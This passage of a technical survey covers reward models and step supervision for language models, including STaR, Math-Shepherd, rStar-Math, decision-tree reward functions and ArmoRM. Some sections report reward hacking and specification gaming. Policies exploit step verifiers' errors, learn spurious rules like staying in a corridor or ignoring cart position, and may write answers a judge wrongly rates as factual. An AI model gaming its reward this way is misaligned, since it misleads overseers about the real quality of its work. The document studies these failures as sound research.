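On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the method reached 72.5 per cent with hints and 68.8 per cent without them. The same model reached 60.0 per cent when trained to give answers directly, and a model about 30 times larger trained that way reached 73.0 per cent. On GSM8K, the score rose from 5.8 per cent with direct answers to 10.7 per cent with the method and hints. Hints contributed only 0.6 points of that rise, since they yielded usable solutions to just 0.5 per cent of the training problems.

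Zelikman and colleagues point out that this filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For question $x$ with known answer $y$, the model writes reasoning $\hat r$ and answer $\hat y$, and the expected reward increases fastest in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{y} = y)\;\nabla \ln p(\hat{r}, \hat{y} \mid x)\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not, so wrong solutions are left out. For the train question, STaR would train on A and B and discard C and D. GRPO would also train on C and D, making them less probable.

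The filter lets through lucky guesses as well as good reasoning. CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so a model that guesses is right about 20 per cent of the time, whatever it writes beforehand. Some of the solutions that passed only restated the question and said that the answer fitted. Sampling more varied solutions made this worse, and on arithmetic the model's written working eventually became meaningless. Zelikman and colleagues left open the problem of how to filter out bad reasoning. Researchers still use STaR for comparison, and *EpiCaR* (2026) associates it with a large loss of calibration, meaning that the model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to how often it is right.

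### Human labels for single steps

Checking each step is the obvious way to catch a right answer reached by bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared labels on steps with labels on final answers, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K. Annotators saw the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Steps before it counted as correct and later steps as incorrect. Discarding unreliable annotations left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

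The study measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a right final answer contained a wrong step. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote on the final answer or a verifier selected one.

| Training of the policy | Selection | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own correct solutions, as in STaR | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
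| Own correct solutions, as in STaR | verifier trained on answer labels | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | verifier trained on answer labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | verifier trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as imitation, but the reasoning behind them was faulty much more often. The step labels made little difference to the verifier. The gap between 4.4 and 3.5 per cent is far smaller than the disagreement between annotators. Counting only the mistakes both annotators marked would give 0.6 and 0.5 per cent, and counting all those either one marked would give 8.3 and 6.5. Uesato and colleagues also found that the predictions of the verifier trained on answer labels agreed more closely with the human step labels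 than with the answer labels. It had apparently learned to recognise correct steps in short arithmetic problems without any labels for them, though they warn that this may depend on the data set.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI reached a different result with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many labels. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. Annotators labelled 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems as positive, negative or neutral, again stopping at the first mistake. The researchers mostly chose solutions to label that their current step verifier scored highly but whose final answers were wrong, because the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each.

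GPT-4 models trained on either step labels or answer labels each selected one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The models trained on step labels scored each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that its steps were correct.

| Selection method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Verifier trained on step labels | 78.2% |
| Verifier trained on answer labels | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

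The step verifier's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics examinations, with 100 solutions to each question, the step verifier chose correctly 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the answer verifier and 61.3 per cent for the majority vote.

The two verifiers had trained on different solutions as well as different kinds of label. The answer verifier's training set was about ten times larger, but its solutions had not been selected for being deceptive. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, using the large step verifier in place of annotators. They trained every small verifier on the same solutions and varied only the labels. Step labels gave clearly better results at every amount of data. Labels for whole solutions, based on the large verifier's judgement of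 the steps, came second, and automatic checks of the final answer came last. Some of the benefit of step labels thus came from not rewarding correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, and the rest came from locating the mistake. Choosing deceptive solutions made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

Lightman and colleagues did not train the policy with these verifiers, so their result applies only to selecting solutions. They scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, which can favour a short solution with a doubtful step over a long one without any. For example, twenty steps scored 0.95 each multiply to 0.36, while two such steps and one scored 0.5 multiply to 0.45. Some later researchers use the lowest step score instead, which favours the long solution in this example.

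### Automatic step labels

Marking 800,000 steps by hand takes a great deal of skilled work. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a calculation that needs only the correct final answer. The method stops a solution after the step in question, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many of the completions reach that answer.

Suppose one solution to the train question begins by adding the 35 minutes to 14:40, which gives 15:15. A model completes it eight times, and six completions reach 17:15. The step's value is

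$$v = \frac{\text{completions that end correctly}}{\text{all completions}} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75$$

Wang and colleagues call this the soft estimate. They also define a hard estimate, which is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 if none does. The step gets 1 by that rule. A verifier then trains on these labels with the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, added up over the steps. For a step with label $y_t$ and predicted score $r_t$,

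$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \big[\, y_t \ln r_t + (1 - y_t)\ln(1 - r_t) \,\big]$$

The value measures how promising a partial solution is for the model that completes it, not whether the last step is correct. Suppose another solution begins by treating 2 h 35 min as 235 minutes, and one of the eight completions notices the mistake and still reaches 17:15. The soft estimate is 0.125, but the hard estimate is again 1, so the false step gets the same label as the correct one. This becomes more likely with more completions. If each completion has a one-in-ten chance of recovering, the hard rule accepts the false step 34 per cent of the time with four completions and 57 per cent with eight. Conversely, a correct first step towards a hard proof can get a value of zero if the model is too weak to finish the proof.

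Wang and colleagues checked the labels against their own marks for 160 steps from GSM8K. With four completions by a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard estimate was right 86 per cent of the time, but it became less accurate with more completions. The soft estimate moved closer to the human marks as the number of completions increased. Verifiers trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well. The main experiments used the hard estimate, with eight completions per step, because it fitted standard training software.

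When choosing from 256 solutions to each MATH problem, their step verifier scored 44.5 per cent with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 40.4 per cent for a verifier trained on answer labels. With DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller, at 47.0 to 45.3 per cent. The step verifier also outperformed one trained on OpenAI's human labels, but the automatic data set was four times as large and its solutions came from models more like the ones under test, so this does not mean that automatic labels are better than human ones.

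Unlike Lightman and colleagues, they also used the step scores as rewards in training, paying the policy at the end of each step instead of only at the end of the answer. The results for Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, put the different uses of labelled data side by side, with one attempt per problem:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked solutions | 77.9% | 28.6% |
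| Then fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| Or reinforcement learning with an answer-trained verifier | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Or reinforcement learning with step rewards | 84.1% | 33.0% |

All three additions helped, and the step rewards helped most. But the verifier was then less useful for choosing among solutions from the policy it had trained. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, picking the highest-scoring of 256 solutions gave 41.1 per cent accuracy, while a majority vote gave 42.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original verifier was no longer good enough for the stronger policy. Both reinforcement learning runs used learned verifiers, so neither tested a reward taken directly from the answer key.

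Producing the labels takes computing instead of human work. A five-step solution needs 40 completions, eight for each step, and Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions. They describe the computing as demanding but much cheaper than hiring annotators.

### Monte Carlo tree search and rStar-Math

Completing every step the same number of times wastes computing on partial solutions that have almost no chance. Monte Carlo tree search, a method that became well known through programs for the game of Go, uses the results so far to decide where to sample next. Each node of its search tree is a partial solution, and each branch is a possible next step. One round of the search has four parts:

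1. Start at the question and follow the most promising branches down to a node that still has untried next steps.
2. Have the policy write a new step there, which adds a node.
3. Complete the solution from the new node and check the final answer. (Some versions have a model estimate the value instead.)
4. Record the result at every node along the path, updating each one's share of successes.

Promising can mean either that a branch has done well or that the search has hardly tried it. A common formula adds the two together. For a branch with $w$ successes in $n$ visits, where the search has visited the node above it $N$ times, the priority is

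$$\frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

The developer chooses $c$, which sets the weight of exploration. Suppose that, for the train question, the branch that adds the minutes first has succeeded on six of eight visits and the branch that adds the hours first has succeeded on one of two. With $c = 1$, their priorities are 0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29 and 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the search tries the second branch again despite its lower success rate. If that attempt fails, the second branch's priority falls to 1.23 and the first's rises to 1.30, so the search visits the first branch next.

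In January 2025, *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this search to produce training data for small models and to answer questions at test time. DeepSeek reported in the same month that tree search had not worked for it. In rStar-Math, the policy writes each step as an explanation and Python code, and running the code helps to verify the step. Training started from 747,000 problems, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The policy and the step-scoring model then went through four rounds of training, and the search in each round supplied better data for the next.

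Guan and colleagues paired high-value steps with low-value ones and trained the step scorer to rank the high-value step in each pair higher, rather than to reproduce the branch values. They therefore called it a process preference model. The ranking loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to two steps that continue the same partial solution.

Ranking is attractive because sampling error is less likely to change the order of two well-separated steps than their measured values. Suppose one step has a true success rate of 0.75 and another has 0.25, and the policy completes a solution eight times from each. The measured value of the first is exactly 0.75 only 31 per cent of the time, and otherwise it is off by at least 0.125. Yet the second step has more successes than the first in less than 1 per cent of cases, and they tie in about 2 per cent. A model that fits the values is also trained on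 these errors, while a model that learns the order of well-separated pairs is almost unaffected by them. Ranking does not correct a bias shared by all the completions, such as a weak policy's inability to finish a good but difficult approach. It also loses some information. If the two steps in every pair share a beginning, adding a constant to the scores of all steps that follow the same beginning does not change the loss, so the loss does not determine how steps in different parts of the tree compare.

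Guan and colleagues report that the method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH from 58.8 to 90.0 per cent and a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi model's from 41.4 to 86.4 per cent. They say the Qwen score is 4.5 percentage points higher than that of OpenAI's o1-preview. The Qwen system also solved an average of 53.3 per cent of the problems on the AIME, a qualifying examination for the US mathematical olympiad. These scores include guided search at test time, so they measure the combined effect of better data, four rounds of training and extra computing per question. Guan and colleagues describe the ranking model as more effective than one trained on step scores. PRISM, a later comparison, examined this question by testing different losses for step scorers.

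### Comparisons arranged in trees

Trees can also organise comparisons between longer pieces of work. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024), Yuan and colleagues built a data set for their Eurus models in which each tree starts from one question. One correct and one incorrect attempt by a model form a pair. The incorrect attempt then receives feedback, for instance from running its code, and the next pair branches from there. The trees hold roughly 220,000 pairs for 86,000 questions, including both first attempts and corrections of earlier mistakes.

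Yuan and colleagues found that DPO, which worked well for conversation, could make these models worse at reasoning. DPO only widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and it can do so while both become less probable. In chat this may do little harm because many replies are acceptable, but a mathematics problem has few correct solutions to spare. For their reward model, they therefore added two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss:

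$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(r_c - r_r) - \ln \sigma(r_c) - \ln \sigma(-r_r)$$

The added terms push the score of the correct answer $r_c$ up and that of the incorrect answer $r_r$ down. Scores of −1 and −3 have the same gap as scores of 1 and −1, so the first term is 0.13 in both cases, but the added terms come to 1.36 for the first pair and 0.63 for the second. The loss combines a comparison with a labelled example, since it now depends on whether each answer is correct as well as which one is better.

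Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked whether the arrangement of comparisons affects how well a reward model generalises. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, they generated answers that share a beginning and then branch, and had a judge compare the finished answers. Because the answers overlap, each comparison also provides information about the shared parts. Their analysis predicts that, with $n$ comparisons, tree-structured data can reduce uncertainty about rewards by a factor of up to the order of

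$$\frac{\ln n}{\ln \ln n}$$

relative to answers generated independently. The factor grows slowly, from about 4.1 at 10,000 comparisons to 4.7 at 100,000, and the theory leaves an unknown constant in front of it. In experiments on three language tasks, policies trained with the tree-structured data won 65 per cent of comparisons with the baselines on average. This is a useful gain for the same number of labels, though much smaller than the theoretical factor might suggest.

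### Step rewards and step checkers in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 researchers had begun to grow trees during reinforcement learning, which removes the need for a separate step verifier. If half of the answers to a question are right, and three quarters of those that continue from a particular step are right, that step earns credit of +0.25. If the share falls to a quarter after the next step, that step earns −0.5. *TreeRL* (2025), by Hou and colleagues, uses this kind of credit and branches where the policy is most uncertain, since branching where it would almost always write the same step yields little information. The values come from the current policy, so they do not go out of date as the Math-Shepherd verifier did, but they are still estimates from a handful of samples and depend on a checkable final answer.

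*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites research by Zheng and colleagues in which existing learned step verifiers typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Ordinary language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step did better. A model prompted this way can work through the calculation before judging a step, which a verifier that outputs only one number per step cannot do.

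Such critics can also learn from answer labels alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method called TIPS, in which a model writes an assessment of a solution and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Training rewards only the accuracy of this prediction. Assessments that find the real mistake are more likely to end in the right prediction, so they tend to earn higher advantages, and the model gets better at judging steps. The method assumes that the validity of the steps determines the outcome. A solution that reaches the correct answer, 17:15, through two errors that cancel out would teach the model to approve both errors.

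Using step scores as the main reward also risks reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on a step verifier's scores can exploit the verifier's systematic errors. Longer solutions give the policy more chances to do this. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar criticism and proposes that a program check each step, using the input and output types that each operation declares. These checks need no step labels and involve no learned judge that a policy could exploit. However, they only suit work that can be divided into operations with declared types, and an operation can return the right type of result with the wrong value. The same paper points to recent step verifiers that learn from formal verification tools instead of human annotators.

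Outside mathematics, what counts as a correct step is often less clear. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, developers usually have to estimate an action's value from the task's outcome. Relying on outcomes is difficult in laboratory work, because trying each possible continuation would take real experiments. *BioPRM* (2026) therefore returns to annotated steps, with a collection of biological protocols and a verifier that checks every step, identifies the type of error and separately assesses the whole protocol.

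## Decision trees as reward functions, 2021 to 2025

In 2021, researchers began replacing the neural network with a decision tree to make learned rewards easier to read. The early experiments used simulated vehicles and games, where good behaviour depends on measurable quantities such as height and speed. Applying the idea to language models took longer because researchers first had to turn qualities such as helpfulness into numbers.

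### Growing a tree

To grow a tree from comparisons, a program starts with all of them in one group. It then looks for the threshold question that best separates the comparisons the first answer won from those the second answer won. The usual measure is the log-loss. If the first answer won $w$ of the comparisons in a group and lost $l$, the group's loss is

$$L = -w \ln p - l \ln(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{w}{w+l}$$

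Suppose the first explanation won four of eight comparisons between explanations of the train times. Then $p$ is 0.5 and the loss is 8 × 0.693 = 5.55. The program tries the question "Is the first explanation at least one point clearer than the second?" The first explanation won three of the four comparisons where the answer is yes, and one of the four where it is no. Each group has a loss of 2.25, so the total falls to 4.50. A question that left both groups tied at 2 to 2 would have kept the total at 5.55. The program tries every feature and every useful threshold, keeps the question with the lowest total, and repeats the search within each new group. When it stops, each leaf holds the share of its comparisons that the first explanation won, here 0.75 and 0.25.

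If the program kept splitting until each comparison had its own leaf, the loss would be zero, but the tree would only have memorised eight results. Developers therefore limit the tree's depth or prune it by merging leaves that add little accuracy. The program also evaluates only one question at a time, so it can miss a feature that matters only in combination with another. If the data contain scores instead of wins and losses, the program minimises the squared differences from each group's average, and each leaf holds its group's average.

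A small tree has few possible outputs, but adding the outputs of many trees can give each item a finely graded score. Microsoft researchers developed LambdaMART, a well-known method of this kind, for ranking search results. It scores an item by adding the outputs of perhaps hundreds of small trees, each multiplied by a small weight. The program grows the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the ordering errors that remain. For every pair of items, it calculates a push that would move the better item up and the worse one down. The push has the same form as the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss, so it is stronger when the pair is in the wrong order. The program multiplies the push by the change in ranking quality from swapping the two items, so mistakes near the top of the list count for more. The drawback is that nobody can read hundreds of trees as one explanation.

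### Reward trees for simulated tasks

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022; first released in 2021) introduced single reward trees learned from human comparisons. At each moment of a run, the tree compares measurements such as position and speed with thresholds until it reaches a leaf, which holds the reward for that moment. The rewards add up to a score for the whole run, as they did for the clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.

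The method was tested on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, driving a car to a goal, and crossing a maze to reach food without touching lava. Each task used about 600 comparisons, or roughly an hour of human time. When a program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, policies trained on the trees did as well as an agent trained on the true reward in the pendulum and car tasks, and slightly worse in the other two. When 62 people made the comparisons, the method worked for the pendulum and the spacecraft but failed for the car and the maze.

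The tree showed why the car failed. Two of its questions correctly rewarded being close to the goal, but others penalised the car for leaving a corridor, about 3.3 units wide, that ran straight ahead of its starting position. The car always started facing right, and in most of the recorded runs that reached the goal it had driven straight there. People preferred those runs, and the method could not separate the effect of reaching the goal from the effect of staying in the corridor, a problem researchers call causal confusion. In one late episode, the trained policy drove the car straight ahead although the goal was behind it.

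A different failure appeared when one person made comparisons while the policy was still learning. Bewley and Lecue stopped updating the tree after the first 100 runs. The policy continued to earn high rewards from the tree, but its true performance declined. In the landing task, the tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, so the policy crashed the spacecraft. Spreading the same number of comparisons over more of the training produced a tree that penalised fast descents, and the landings became softer. The Pong experiments had also shown the need for comparisons of current behaviour, but their learned reward was a neural network, so nobody could inspect it for the missing condition.

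### From comparisons to a pruned tree

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, applied an improved version to simulated fast jets, whose good handling expert pilots can recognise but cannot always explain. The method has four stages:

1. Estimate a score for each flight by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons.
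2. Give each leaf the average score per time step of the flights that passed through it, weighted by the time they spent there.
3. Grow the tree by repeatedly choosing the question that leaves the fewest comparisons in the wrong order.
4. Prune it back to the size with the lowest sum of ordering errors and a small penalty for each leaf.

Estimating a separate score for every flight is feasible because the experiments used 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights, so each flight appeared in ten on average. The second stage divides credit roughly. Suppose three flights have average scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 per second and spend four, two and three seconds in a leaf. The leaf's reward is (4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2)/9 = 0.58. Any state that good flights often pass through gets a high reward, even if it didn't make them good, which explains how a corridor can receive credit that belongs to the goal.

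The three tasks were following another aircraft on a straight course, chasing one on an erratic course, and approaching a runway. Engineers chose 30 features, such as distance, altitude and roll angle. Bewley and colleagues measured how much worse a policy performed when a tree or a neural network replaced the true reward. In the table, 0 means the policy did as well as one given the true reward, and 1 means it did no better than random control. Each figure is the median of ten runs.

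| Task | Neural network | Tree grown to reduce ordering errors | Tree grown to reduce squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The trees had about 20 leaves and lost between 4 and 12 per cent when the program grew them to reduce ordering errors. They lost most in Follow, where the true reward changes smoothly with the features. A tree gives the same reward everywhere within a leaf, so it can only approximate such a reward in steps. In Follow and Land, these trees put more comparisons in the right order than the neural networks did, but the networks produced better policies. As in the experiments with strength of preference, ordering pairs correctly was not enough to make a good reward.

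The best Chase tree had 17 leaves. It included the most important safety rule, a heavy penalty below an altitude of 50, and only 8 of 500 flights broke that rule. It missed the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft because its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. Bewley and colleagues also found a leaf with a suspiciously high reward. The leaf contained one time step from one good flight, so the score of that flight alone set the leaf's reward. They could trace the altitude penalty back to 49 comparisons, all of which favoured the flight that stayed higher.

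A program, rather than pilots, made the comparisons in these experiments. It used reward formulas that Bewley and colleagues had written, and every quantity in the formulas was among the 30 features. Performance held up until about 20 per cent of the comparisons were wrong. Real pilots may judge by something that nobody has measured, which a tree could not use in its splits.

### Trees that gradients can train

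Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, removed the need for hand-chosen features by growing trees on raw images. Ordinary trees are hard to train with gradients because a small change to a threshold usually changes no output at all. Kalra and Brown replaced each yes-or-no question with a probability of going left, which a small trainable function calculates from the image. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. With $P_\ell(x)$ for the probability that input $x$ reaches leaf $\ell$, and $v_\ell$ for the leaf's value, the reward is

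$$r(x) = \sum_\ell P_\ell(x)\, v_\ell$$

The soft reward is the average of the leaf values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf, and gradients from the Bradley–Terry loss can adjust every part of it. The hard reward is the value of the most probable leaf, so unlike the soft reward, it comes from a single path that a person can follow. If an image has a 0.6 chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 0.4 chance of reaching one worth 0, the soft reward is 0.6 and the hard reward is 1.

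One set of tests used grids of handwritten digits, where the hidden reward for visiting a square was the digit in it. The table gives the results for trees whose leaves could take any value between a fixed minimum and maximum.

| Measure | Digits | Tree, soft reward | Tree, hard reward | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons in the right order | 0–3 | 96.5% | 94.1% | 99.2% |
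| Held-out comparisons in the right order | 0–9 | 90.8% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Return as a share of the best possible | 0–3 | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Return as a share of the best possible | 0–9 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |

The soft trees performed nearly as well as the neural networks, while the hard trees lost more performance as the task grew. The trees also became harder to interpret. With four digits and three questions, images of each question's weights showed the strokes that separated a 1 from a 2, but Kalra and Brown found it hard to say what the tree had learned when there were ten digits and the tree was four questions deep.

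In CartPole, a standard task, the policy must keep a pole upright on a moving cart without letting the cart leave its track. The training comparisons came from random behaviour, in which the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the edge. The tree therefore learned to reward a nearly upright pole and had no clear rule about the cart's position. Policies trained on it balanced the pole for 191 to 200 of 200 time steps on average, so nothing looked wrong. When the cart started at the edge of the track, policies trained on the same reward lasted about 8 steps, compared with 172 for policies trained on the true reward. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because the policy does the right thing for the wrong reason until conditions change. The neural network reward had the same fault, and its policies lasted 21 steps. With the tree, a person could see the fault before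 running any reinforcement learning.

They found similar faults in two Atari games. In Breakout, where the player earns points by hitting bricks with a ball, the tree rewarded pictures with bricks already missing. In Beam Rider, the screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys an enemy and when the player loses a life, and the tree gave destroyed enemies a low reward. Policies trained on the tree's reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Policies trained on a neural network's reward did the same, but the network's fault became apparent only after training.

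The trees scored well below the network in these games. With the best and worst quarters of the results left out, the best tree averaged 29 points in Breakout to the network's 49, and 95 in Beam Rider to the network's 255. The best tree in each game used soft rewards, which blend all the leaves. Hard rewards, the version that a person could read, were thus less useful for training on complex tasks. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards give the policy too little guidance because they change only when an input crosses into another leaf.

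### Learned weights for named qualities

Text has no altitude or roll angle for a tree to test. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, had a language model measure 13 qualities of each answer, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and whether it gave enough detail, and added the answer's length. They then used human comparisons to find the weights, whereas developers of weighted checklists later wrote weights by hand. With $f_c(A)$ for answer A's score on quality $c$, and $\lambda_c$ for the weight of that quality, the model is

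$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c \lambda_c\,[f_c(A) - f_c(B)]\Big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum as the score, and fitting it is ordinary logistic regression. Go and colleagues first rescaled each quality to have a standard deviation of 1, which makes the weights comparable. When GPT-3.5 measured the qualities, the largest weights were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for enough detail and 0.187 for factuality. An answer that is one standard deviation better on all three and equal on the rest scores 0.668 higher, so the model predicts a 66 per cent chance that it will be preferred.

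They compared this with an ordinary reward model by using each to choose the best of 16 answers. Claude 2 then compared the chosen answer with a random one from the same 16. On Anthropic's data set of assistant conversations, the chosen answer won 81.0 per cent of the time when GPT-3.5 measured the qualities, 74.2 per cent when the smaller Flan-T5 did, and 58.8 per cent when an ordinary reward model built on the same Flan-T5 made the choice. On questions from online forums, the two Flan-T5 methods scored 58.0 and 56.4 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

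The model had only 14 weights to estimate, which limited how much it could fit chance patterns in the data. Two copies trained on separate sets of comparisons agreed closely once each set contained more than about 500 comparisons, while ordinary reward models disagreed much more. The weighted models also showed less over-optimization in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. These tests all used best-of-$n$ sampling. A policy trained with these rewards could learn to write answers that GPT-3.5 wrongly scores as factual, and a readable weight on factuality would not prevent this.

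Fixed weights are a poor fit for a model that answers every kind of question. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, whose weights depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues took an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and trained a new last layer to predict 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity. A second, smaller network takes the model's representation of the prompt as input and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that sum to 1. They trained that network on comparisons, with the rest of the model fixed.

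The weights can change which answer wins. Suppose answer B to the train question (right but terse) scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.3 for clarity, and answer C (wrong but clear) scores 0.1 and 0.9. If the weights are 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for clarity, B wins by 0.72 to 0.34. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, C wins by 0.74 to 0.42. The weights are the same for all answers to one prompt, so within a GRPO group the score is a weighted sum, and enough clarity can make up for a wrong answer unless the weights rule it out. A decision tree can prevent this by testing correctness first, and the gates that developers adopted in 2026 are short trees of this kind.

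Most of the 19 ratings rose with the length of the answer, so any positive weights would have favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ was chosen so that the corrected rating no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference data set. The correction holds on average for that data, but length may still affect the score in other kinds of text.

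RewardBench tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it started from and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. The gain over the starting model came mainly from reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat (76.8 against 65.1). Wang and colleagues had added the ratings, the changing weights and ten sets of comparisons, and did not test fixed weights on the same ratings, so the source of the improvement is uncertain.

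ArmoRM is only partly interpretable. A person can read the 19 ratings and their weights for a given prompt, but a neural network with three hidden layers sets those weights, so the reasons for them are hard to see. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting reward models, notes that no single set of weights summarises ArmoRM, because the weights vary between prompts. Other researchers have used ArmoRM to guide searches. In *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025), it scores the candidate rewrites in a search tree, without a decision tree.

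### Li's decision-tree reward models

In January 2025 Min Li combined ArmoRM's ratings with a decision tree, in a post on the website of RLHFlow, an open-source project on reward models. The post first uses trees to describe how people and language models choose between answers. The data came from HelpSteer2, in which people rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Li had 34 language models choose between the answers in 2,448 pairs, and showed each pair in both orders to detect models that favoured an answer because of its position. Thirteen models made the same choice in both orders less than half the time, and Li left out those that did so less than 20 per cent of the time.

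For each remaining model, and for the human annotators, Li grew a tree to predict the choices from the differences between the two answers' ratings. The program used the log-loss, as in the example of eight comparisons, and stopped at a depth of three, which worked well on separate validation data. The trees for people and for GPT-4o both split first on helpfulness, then correctness, then coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B split first on verbosity and used correctness only further down. Li concludes that this small model overvalues long answers.

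The trees show which ratings predict a choice, but a rating can predict a choice without causing it. Llama-3.1-8B may have chosen answers that people rate as verbose because of some other property those answers share. The human tree is also less informative than it looks, because the helpfulness rating is an overall judgement of the answer. Finding that people prefer the more helpful answer therefore comes close to restating the preference. A tree grown without that rating would reveal more about what makes an answer better.

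To build a reward model, Li needed predicted ratings for new answers. Li started with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a Bradley–Terry reward model with 27 billion parameters, and trained a new last layer to predict the five HelpSteer2 ratings, leaving the rest unchanged, as Wang and colleagues had done. A depth-3 tree then took the differences between two answers' predicted ratings and returned the probability that people would prefer the first. Its root tested very small differences in helpfulness, around 0.03 points. Li built a second version from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

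| Model | Starting model on RewardBench | With ratings and tree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 94.5 |

The larger model came first in the post's ranking. Its score is not directly comparable with ArmoRM's 89.0, which includes some older test sets at half weight. ArmoRM averages 90.8 on the four main categories alone.

The improvement of 1.1 points removed about a fifth of the starting model's errors, but the post does not show that the tree was responsible, because Li changed both the training on ratings and the way of combining them. A fair test would compare the tree with logistic regression on the same five predicted ratings, or with simply choosing the answer with the higher predicted helpfulness, but the post reports neither comparison. If either method also scored 95.4, the tree would have made the choices easier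 to interpret but no more accurate.

RewardBench also had little room left to separate good reward models, since the twelve in Li's ranking all scored between 93.1 and 95.4. Newer tests, such as RM-Bench and JudgeBench, were harder. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports reward models that were close to 10 per cent more accurate on these two tests than the previous leaders, which came from the same Skywork family as Li's starting models. The best of the new models still scored only 73.7 per cent on JudgeBench.

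### Using a pairwise tree in training

A tree three questions deep has at most $2^3 = 8$ leaves, so it can return at most eight different probabilities. RewardBench checks only which answer the model ranks higher, so the coarse output does not lower the score. GRPO, however, needs a number for each answer, and Li's tree gives a probability for a pair. A developer could compare every answer with the others in its group and use its average chance of winning as the reward. This would add little computing, because the large model has to rate each answer only once and the tree takes almost no time.

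The tree can still give inconsistent predictions when two answers swap places. Suppose the root tests whether the first answer leads by more than 0.03 in helpfulness, and pairs that fail the test reach a leaf that gives the first answer a 0.3 probability of winning. Two answers that differ by only 0.01 fail the test in either order, so the tree predicts that whichever comes first will probably lose. Averaging each answer's probability over both orders would correct this, giving each answer 0.5.

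A tree can also produce cycles. Imagine one that prefers the more helpful answer if the lead is greater than 1 and otherwise prefers the more correct one:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 | 1 |
| Y | 2.4 | 2 |
| Z | 1.8 | 3 |

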